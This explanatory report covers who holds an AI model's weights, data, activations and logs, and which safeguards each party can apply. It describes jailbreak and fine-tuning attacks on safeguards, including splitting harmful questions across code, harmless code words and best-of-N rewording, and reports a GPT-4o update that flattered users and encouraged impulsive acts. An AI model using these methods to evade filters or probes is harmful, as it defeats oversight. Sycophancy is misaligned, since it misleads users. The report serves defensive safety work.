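# Who holds an AI model's weights, checkpoints, data and probes, and which safety measures that allows

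## Model artifacts, the parties that hold them, and when a safeguard is available

A trained AI model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it answers. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Before it reaches a user, a model may pass through several organisations, such as the company that trained it, a cloud business that rents it out, and a hospital that adapts it to its own paperwork. Each ends up with different pieces, and an organisation can use a safety method only if it has the pieces that method works on.

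A filter is a separate classifier that reads a model's inputs or outputs as text and can block them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can send every request through a filter, and users can't turn it off, though they may find wording that gets past it. If the company publishes the weights and packages the same filter with them, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, however accurate it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the reasons why downloadable models are hard to manage, and calls such tools "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

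### One model from pretraining to use

Meta released Llama 2 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, in 2023. It is a convenient example because safety researchers use it often and it exists in more than one version.

A developer first pretrains a model by training it to predict text from an enormous corpus, the pretraining data. For current models, the corpus contains trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Anyone who wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the corpus needs access to the corpus and the means to train on it. Developers increasingly keep the corpus private. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

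Pretraining produces the base checkpoint, the weights saved before any training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. To turn the model into an assistant, the developer trains it further on alignment data, which are examples of how it should behave, typically a harmful question paired with a safe answer. The weights saved after this training are the aligned checkpoint. For Llama 2 7B, Meta published both the base checkpoint and the aligned one, which it named Llama-2-7B-chat.

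An aligned checkpoint without its alignment data is not enough for some research. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, wanted to measure how far a model drifts from its alignment data when someone trains it further. They could not use Meta's aligned checkpoint because the measurement requires the examples that produced the alignment. They instead aligned the base checkpoint themselves, using 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset.

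They then fine-tuned the result, which means they trained it further on data for a narrower task, in this case judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They mixed varying amounts of harmful material into the reviews. The more harmful material they used, the more often the model answered harmful questions. Its accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, so a customer who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

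Changing all seven billion weights for a job like this takes a lot of computing resources, so Huang and colleagues, like many practitioners, trained a low-rank update (LoRA), a small set of added weights that stores what fine-tuning changed. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the technique leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the update to that matrix has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. The update is a separate file that one party can keep, sell or delete while another keeps the original weights, but it can't be used without those weights.

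All the artifacts so far are files, but activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing a text, are produced only when the model runs. Anyone who runs the weights on an unlocked machine can record them, but a user of an ordinary commercial service receives only text. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether something, such as harmful intent, is present. It works with the particular model whose activations it was trained on, so a party that holds a probe also needs access to that model's activations to use it.

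Use also produces logs, which are the stored prompts and responses. An operator may keep them for weeks or not at all. Under a zero data retention agreement, it stores none after processing a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists several things a deployer can monitor in a running system, including inputs and outputs, internal computations, user interactions, the model's written reasoning and the hardware. Almost all of these are accessible only to whoever operates the machines.

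### The parties

The developer is the party that trains the model, and it starts with everything described above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "developer" more broadly, as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. The narrower sense is more useful here because parties that adapt a model often lack what the original trainer has. A downstream developer is a party that modifies or builds on someone else's model.

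A cloud host runs a developer's model on its own machines and sells access to it. A fine-tuning provider uses its own machines to train a model, which it may or may not have developed, on a customer's data. A licensee runs a copy on its own premises under a contract. The user types the prompts. One company can play several of these roles. Amazon, for example, hosts Anthropic's Claude models and also develops its own Nova models.

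A single request can involve more parties than the customer may expect. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents a hosted service, lists an infrastructure provider, a serving layer, a model provider and a service operator. In a conventional set-up, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host machine's memory, which would include prompts and activations.

A model hub stores and distributes weights that others upload. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Longpre and colleagues found a growing layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the eventual users, who fine-tune, compress and repackage models. One of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Someone who downloads a Llama model may well have got it from an intermediary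 that has had no dealings with Meta.

An auditor examines a model for someone else's benefit and has only the access that the developer or operator grants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts, reads the answers and receives minimal information about the model. With grey-box access, the auditor receives substantial information. With white-box access, the auditor receives comprehensive information and can examine the model's internals.

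### What "holding" an artifact can mean

A party that holds an artifact may be able to read, run, change, copy or delete it, but not necessarily do all five.

People who use a model over the internet can normally run it but not read its weights. Special hardware can keep the weights unreadable even when the model runs on a computer that the customer owns and keeps on its own premises. In the scheme described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer ships the weights encrypted, with a policy on which software may use them. A key-management authority releases the decryption key only to a workload that can prove it matches the policy, a procedure known as attestation. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points customers to similar protection for weights and prompts when Gemini models run on their premises.

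Fine-tuning services divide control between provider and customer in different ways. A customer of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, can download a copy of the low-rank update (Thinking Machines, *Downloading Weights*) and permanently delete checkpoints (Thinking Machines, *tinker checkpoint*). OpenAI runs its customers' fine-tuned models only until it retires their base models, so OpenAI decides how long the fine-tuned models last.

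Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer delete every copy. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not withdraw in the same way because it had published the weights. People download that model more than three million times a month. A hub can take down its own copy, which stops many casual users, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

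### Six arrangements and who holds what

Writers on AI supply chains noticed early that developers have less control over a model when customers receive more of it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, uses seven supply-chain configurations from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, starting with a company that builds everything in-house. According to Brown, a developer that answers queries through an interface keeps a high level of control, while one that sells direct access to the underlying model has less control over how it is used and knows less about that use.

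Later classifications rank models by openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are published with no restrictions on use. These levels describe what the public can access, but not what other parties hold. For example, a model that customers reach through its developer and the same model rented from a cloud host are both classed as "API access to model", although different companies operate the machines and may keep the logs. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues for asking who can access which component, and the table below follows that approach.

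| Arrangement | Weights | Base checkpoint, pretraining data, alignment data | Low-rank update, if any | Activations (what a probe reads) | Filters and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud resale | Developer; cloud host has the running copy | Developer | Cloud host | Cloud host | Cloud host; no logs under zero data retention |
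| Fine-tuning service | Provider | Original developer, who may also be the provider | Provider; some customers may download it | Provider | Provider |
| Installation on the customer's premises | Developer; licensee has a running copy, sometimes sealed | Developer | Licensee, if the contract allows fine-tuning | On the licensee's machines; unreadable if sealed | Licensee |
| Published weights | Developer and everyone who downloads them | Base checkpoint sometimes public; data mostly with the developer | Whoever fine-tunes | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
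| Model hub | Hub stores what others upload | Only what others upload | Only what others upload | Nobody, unless the hub also runs the model | Download records, but no prompts |

These are the usual holdings, but contracts can change them. The last cell for cloud resale is the surprising one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs each outside developer's models on its Bedrock service in separate accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic, the company that knows the models best, does not receive them.

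The fine-tuning service described in AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* gives customers access to checkpoints from every phase of Nova's development and lets them blend their own data with training data that Amazon has curated. With other fine-tuning services, the developer generally keeps both the checkpoints and the training data.

### Three tests for a safeguard

Whether a given safeguard is available to a given party comes down to three questions.

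**Does the party hold every input the method needs?** Published research often assumes that the party passes this input test. In their work on defenses against harmful fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues assume that the service provider fully controls alignment, fine-tuning and deployment. They also assume it has two datasets, one of harmful questions with safe answers and one of harmful questions with harmful answers. The second must not overlap with the examples an attacker uses. A large developer can meet these conditions, but a hospital that has downloaded an aligned checkpoint has neither dataset. The hospital can look for a public substitute, much as Huang and colleagues did, but their published figure may not reflect how well the defense works with the hospital's data.

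A party may have all the materials a safety method needs without controlling the step at which the method acts, so control has to be tested separately. A developer that has published its weights may know better than anyone how to fine-tune them safely, but it doesn't control how others fine-tune them. A customer of a cloud host may own an excellent set of alignment examples but have no way to train the model on them.

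The **reversal test** is whether the next holder of a model can undo a safeguard. A filter shipped with published weights fails outright, while most other measures pass or fail by degrees. Casper and colleagues argue that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so tamper resistance (how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights or activations) can at best make undoing them burdensome. The test concerns the next holder, not every conceivable one. If the hospital puts a filter in front of its downloaded model and its staff see only a chat window, the staff cannot remove that filter, just as a developer's customers cannot remove the developer's. Open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download, can therefore have filters, but the original developer cannot guarantee one on every copy.

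### Defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is where the control test causes most trouble, and the research literature already sorts defenses by when they act.

Some safeguards act before fine-tuning begins. The developer cleans the pretraining data or alters the alignment training so that the checkpoint it provides is more robust to later changes. *Antibody* (2026) notes as an advantage that the developer does this work only once, however many customers fine-tune the model afterwards.

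Defenses during fine-tuning alter the training job, and Huang and colleagues divide them into four families with quite different requirements. The first limits how far the model may move from its aligned checkpoint, so it requires that checkpoint. The second mixes alignment data into the customer's data, in an amount that must grow with the size of the customer's dataset, which increases the compute each job needs. The third uses particular system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) in training or in use, which works only for a party that also controls how the model will run. The fourth screens harmful examples out of the training data, so someone must be allowed to read that data.

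After fine-tuning, a defender can try to repair the finished model. Huang and colleagues say providers usually do not rerun the alignment training because it costs too much to repeat for every customer and may damage the skill the customer paid for. Safe LoRA, one of the cheaper repairs researchers have developed, subtracts the weights of the base checkpoint from those of the aligned checkpoint, treats the difference as the direction of safety, and projects the customer's update onto it. It needs both checkpoints, which anyone can download for Llama 2 7B but not for a model whose developer released only the aligned version. Repairing the finished model also gives a provider more control over what it releases, whereas defenses applied earlier may work only for certain training settings.

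Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for attacks on downloadable models, that defenses during and after fine-tuning require central control over the fine-tuning, so they mainly suit commercial services. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot enforce these defenses, and the model includes only the safeguards the developer built into it before release.

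Some downstream developers want to keep the model safe, and they have good reason to take care, since even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model controls the training job as fully as a commercial provider does, and can use a post-hoc safety method (one applied after the model's main training) if they have the inputs it needs. A downloader who wants to remove the refusals won't use these methods, so the original developer can rely only on the measures it took before release, to the extent that they survive.

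## Filters and activation probes on a model the developer serves itself

A developer that serves its own model passes all three tests. Many of the published measurements of filters and probes were made in this setting, so they show what the methods can do when the developer has all the access they require.

A developer that serves its own model also trains it to refuse harmful requests, but that training isn't reliable enough to use alone. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

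### How a text filter works

The developer begins with a written policy. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a class that includes nerve agents. A language model then writes many example conversations, some that the policy allows and some that it forbids, and the developer trains a classifier, often a smaller language model, to tell the two kinds apart. In use, the classifier scores each text, and the server blocks any text whose score exceeds a threshold.

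*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier ran while the model was writing, so the server could cut an answer off partway. According to Anthropic, the two classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

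Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, and attackers exploited this. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings", which seems harmless without the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the model's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers countered the attacks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the original pair.

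Because a filter needs only the text, even a business customer who has never had access to the weights can run one.

### How to train a probe

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes four steps.

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0).
2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, h. In a large model the list has several thousand entries.
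3. Find a list of weights w, one for each entry in h, and a constant b, such that score = sigmoid(w·h + b) comes as close as possible to the labels. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The usual penalty for error is −log(score) on a harmful prompt and −log(1 − score) on a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most.
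4. Choose a threshold using labelled prompts that played no part in step 3, and act on any score above it.

A prompt has many tokens, each with its own h, so the developer must decide how to combine their scores. For a complete prompt, the simplest way is to average them. To stop an answer midway, however, the service needs a running score. This complicates training because labels usually apply to whole conversations. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary fitting would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 throughout the opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged w·h + b over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm, and gave the most weight to errors on the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then incurred almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false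 alarm in a harmless conversation.

Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

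### What a probe needs and a filter does not

A probe is tied to one model, so training it requires that model's weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them. A new version of the model may represent the same text differently. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether an unchanged probe stays reliable after routine updates. A developer should therefore retest its probes whenever it updates the model, and retrain them if necessary. A text filter can stay in place because its input is still text.

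A probe also needs access to the model as it runs. Commercial services use serving engines, programs that process many users' requests together on the same chips, and these normally discard activations once the model has used them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had to modify a serving engine to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that collects activations and can connect a probe in two ways. An inline probe makes the response wait for its result, so it can stop the response before the next token. An asynchronous probe avoids this delay by running while the model keeps writing. The operator also decides whether a request goes through unchecked or fails when an inline probe takes too long.

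The third requirement is labelled data, and production probes use a lot of it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI trained a probe for the company's model Beam on more than a million labelled passages. Over half of the training conversations came from deployment, which gives an advantage to a company that operates a service. Trained filters also need labelled examples, but a filter doesn't have to be trained. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made filters out of ordinary Gemini models by giving them written instructions on what to detect.

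### Rare harms and two-stage checks

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests, 10 of them harmful, and its check catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the service refused every flagged request, it would refuse about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one it stopped.

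A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the harmful requests. Developers instead send the flagged requests to a second check that uses more computing. If that check catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 8 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain. The extra computing is manageable because the second check runs on about 1,009 requests instead of a million. However, a harmful request must trip both checks to be caught, so the total caught drops from 9 to about 8. Developers compensate by setting the first threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage only adds some computing.

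Cunningham and colleagues built their final system this way to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because their errors are more independent than those of two text classifiers would be.

The system ran on a month of real traffic from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service but without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes.

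The table compares the system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Cost of the safeguard (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
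| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for serving Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is weaker. The last row has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery, and one or two more would have erased its lead over the two rows above. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounty terms and test questions changed partway through the series. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the test questions, for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found such jailbreaks for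 the system in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Long prompts and requests that look alike

Anthropic's system looks for weapons questions that few ordinary users ask. Cyberattacks are harder to screen for because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In setting the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

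The next table gives error rates for three of their classifiers: a basic linear probe that averages over all tokens, the more elaborate probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text filter.

| Test prompts | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
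| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The basic probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts, some of which ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It averages scores across the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence barely changes the result. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but a long prompt contains many tokens that could trigger a false alarm. One version flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Training on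 long prompts also solved the problem, but required 22 times the resources.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its outputs. The Gemini results only partly support this. The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed about twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

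They also tried a cascade with two thresholds. It used the probe's result when the score was very low or very high and sent the uncertain prompts, about 8%, to Flash. Its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cascade of this kind could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into its live Gemini services.

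A probe's training examples affect how often it mistakes a dangerous topic for a dangerous request. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained simple probes for five open models on 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests. The probes separated new requests of the same broad kinds almost perfectly. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it after an attack. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also lost accuracy on the pairs, so the problem isn't limited to activation probes. Training on matched pairs let the probes separate harmful from legitimate requests again in the three models where Schwarz tried it. A developer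 that wants to avoid blocking legitimate security work should therefore include examples of it in the training data, as Kramár and colleagues did.

Published scores can hide this kind of failure. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't measure how the classifier performs at the threshold a service will use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught only 64% and 72% of the positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Anyone judging a vendor's claim needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, measured on traffic like their own.

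### Probes on agents

Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They pose a further problem because a single session may contain hundreds of harmless steps and a few harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues therefore labelled individual passages, each a request, action or explanation. Their probe has about 350,000 learned numbers and keeps a running memory of the conversation.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text filter, caught 72.7%. They were nearly equal at flagging whole sessions that contained something harmful, with the probe flagging 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs, which matters if the developer wants to block one action and let the rest of the work continue. In 28% of the harmful sessions, however,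 the probe's first alert came after the first harmful passage, too late to block that passage.

The probe also flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions, far too many to refuse outright. But the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the traffic. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

In another test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response count as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

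The probe slowed the service by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but this required a fifth processor alongside the four that ran the model. When the probe shared one of the four, output speed fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Activation steering

A developer with this much access can also change the activations. Activation steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv while the model runs, where v is a fixed list of numbers and α sets the strength. To find v, a developer can run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract the second average from the first. Adding v pushes the model toward the first set, and subtracting it pushes the model away. If α is too large, the model's text becomes incoherent.

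Steering requires no retraining, but it needs the weights, contrasting examples and a serving engine that can alter activations between layers as well as read them. It works on very large models such as Kimi K2. In a live demonstration on the podcast Latent Space, switching on one internal feature made that model write in Gen-Z slang.

That demonstration concerned style, and there is much less evidence for steering as a safeguard in a live service than for detection. Alfano and colleagues suggest that an alert from their probe could trigger steering toward a safe response, and that the steering could stop once the probe's score falls. Their experiments measured the alerts and the speed of the service, but not whether steering produced a safe answer. For now, a developer that needs a dependable response to an alert has better grounds for blocking the answer or sending it to a second check.

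### Withdrawing a model

A developer that serves its own model can also replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had released the update in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

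By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Users therefore had the faulty model for several days, even though OpenAI controlled every copy.

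Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI later concluded that several changes had together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

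A rollback can undo a fault that nobody anticipated, whereas a filter or probe catches only the kinds of harm that someone has thought to specify. To roll back, the developer must notice the fault, have kept the earlier checkpoint and control every machine that serves the model. A rollback also removes the whole update, so OpenAI had to withdraw the April changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent information.

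## Who keeps the logs when a model is sold through a cloud provider

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled every machine that served the model. A developer that sells a model through a cloud provider gives up that control. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't access, and by default AWS doesn't share customers' prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic.

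Many customers choose Bedrock because it has guaranteed that their data won't be shared with Anthropic. A bank that already trusts AWS with its records can use Claude without adding Anthropic to the companies that handle its data. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, that guarantee got Bedrock through customers' procurement and legal reviews.

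### Which checks need stored traffic

Several safeguards still work when a cloud provider runs the model. Refusal training is in the weights, so it works wherever they run. Filters that score each request as it arrives don't need stored text. Probes don't either, but the host must be willing to run them in its serving engine. AWS also runs automated abuse detection on Bedrock, which gives no person access to prompts or outputs.

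A company can keep the results of these checks without keeping the text. On its own API, Anthropic keeps safety classifier results even for customers whose prompts it does not store, and it uses those results to enforce its usage policy.

A filter's results alone can expose some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets through. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The filter would still block about 297 of the 300, and anyone who counted the flags on that account would notice the attack, even after the host had deleted the prompts.

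Other attacks raise no flags. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security staff ask both questions every day, so only a person or program that can read the two conversations together has grounds for suspicion. Detecting a thief who uses a company's stolen credentials also requires reading requests together, since each one may look like ordinary work.

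Logs also let a reviewer check whether a flag was right, and they supply real examples for training the next classifier, as they did for Reflection AI's probe. A developer that never receives its customers' traffic has to invent its examples or buy them.

### Bedrock's retention modes

Since June 2026, Bedrock customers have controlled storage through a setting with four modes. The table follows AWS's guide as it stood that month.

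| Mode | What AWS stores | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | Nothing |
| `default` | Whatever the model's own policy requires, which may be nothing | Nothing |
| `provider_data_share` | Prompts and outputs, if the model requires it | The same, if the model requires it |
| `inherit` | Follows the setting one level up | Follows the setting one level up |

A customer can choose a mode for one project or for a whole account. Bedrock uses the project's mode first, then the account's if the project inherits, and then the model's default. Each model also has a list of modes it permits, and Bedrock blocks any request made under a mode that isn't on the list. If a customer who has chosen `none` switches to a model that doesn't permit it, Bedrock therefore blocks their requests instead of retaining their data. An organisation can also adopt a policy that stops its staff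 from choosing any mode except `none`.

### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. From that day, Anthropic required prompts and outputs for both models to be stored for 30 days on every platform, including for customers who previously had zero data retention. It argued that espionage and extortion campaigns can be detected only by looking across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open those that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

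On Bedrock, the two models could be used only with `provider_data_share`. According to the June version of AWS's guide, AWS would share customers' prompts and outputs with Anthropic. However, Anthropic's page on the policy and AWS's current rules both say that the retained Bedrock data stays in AWS.

The June terms left a gap in what Anthropic received. If a safety classifier declined a request to Fable 5, the customer could use a credit to send the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had its own data rules, so Anthropic would receive the declined request but not Opus's answer.

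Customers objected quickly, and InfoQ collected several complaints. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had abandoned the neutral position between customers and developers that made Bedrock worth using. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, another company handling the customer's data, so regulated organisations would have to amend contracts and re-examine their legal basis for each use. Farris also warned that US authorities could demand data that Anthropic held on European organisations. A German user called the change a deal breaker. A user with health records asked whether Anthropic would sign the contract US law requires before anyone shares such records, since the existing one was with AWS.

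Some complaints were about how AWS launched the sharing option. AWS introduced it at the same minute as the models, without warning security teams. It also logged changes to the setting under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a security team watching the usual source would not have seen an employee turn sharing on.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. InfoQ reports that Anthropic cited a US government export control directive. Opus 4.8 and the other models on Bedrock stayed available.

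During the episode, Anthropic couldn't shut down the models on Bedrock on its own because it had no access to the accounts where they ran, so it had to ask AWS. Customers had no copies of the weights to fall back on, so once AWS acted, the withdrawal reached everyone, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published.

AWS had good reason to comply, however, because a government directive had prompted the request. A host might act more slowly if a developer wanted to withdraw a model over its own safety concerns, particularly if the host's customers relied on the model and the host saw no problem with it. A contract that commits the host to a deadline for withdrawing models would give the developer more assurance than the June precedent does.

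Revoking access is also easier to reverse than deleting weights. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists it and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, as generally available there, while access to Mythos 5 is limited to approved partners.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic still called its retention rule essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. The company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

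OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it previewed a different answer to the same problem, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI built it for customers of its own API, but the customer's storage is usually rented from a cloud provider, so three companies are again involved. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes the storage steps from OpenAI's implementation guide. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

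1. A classifier checks each interaction separately, as it already did under zero data retention.
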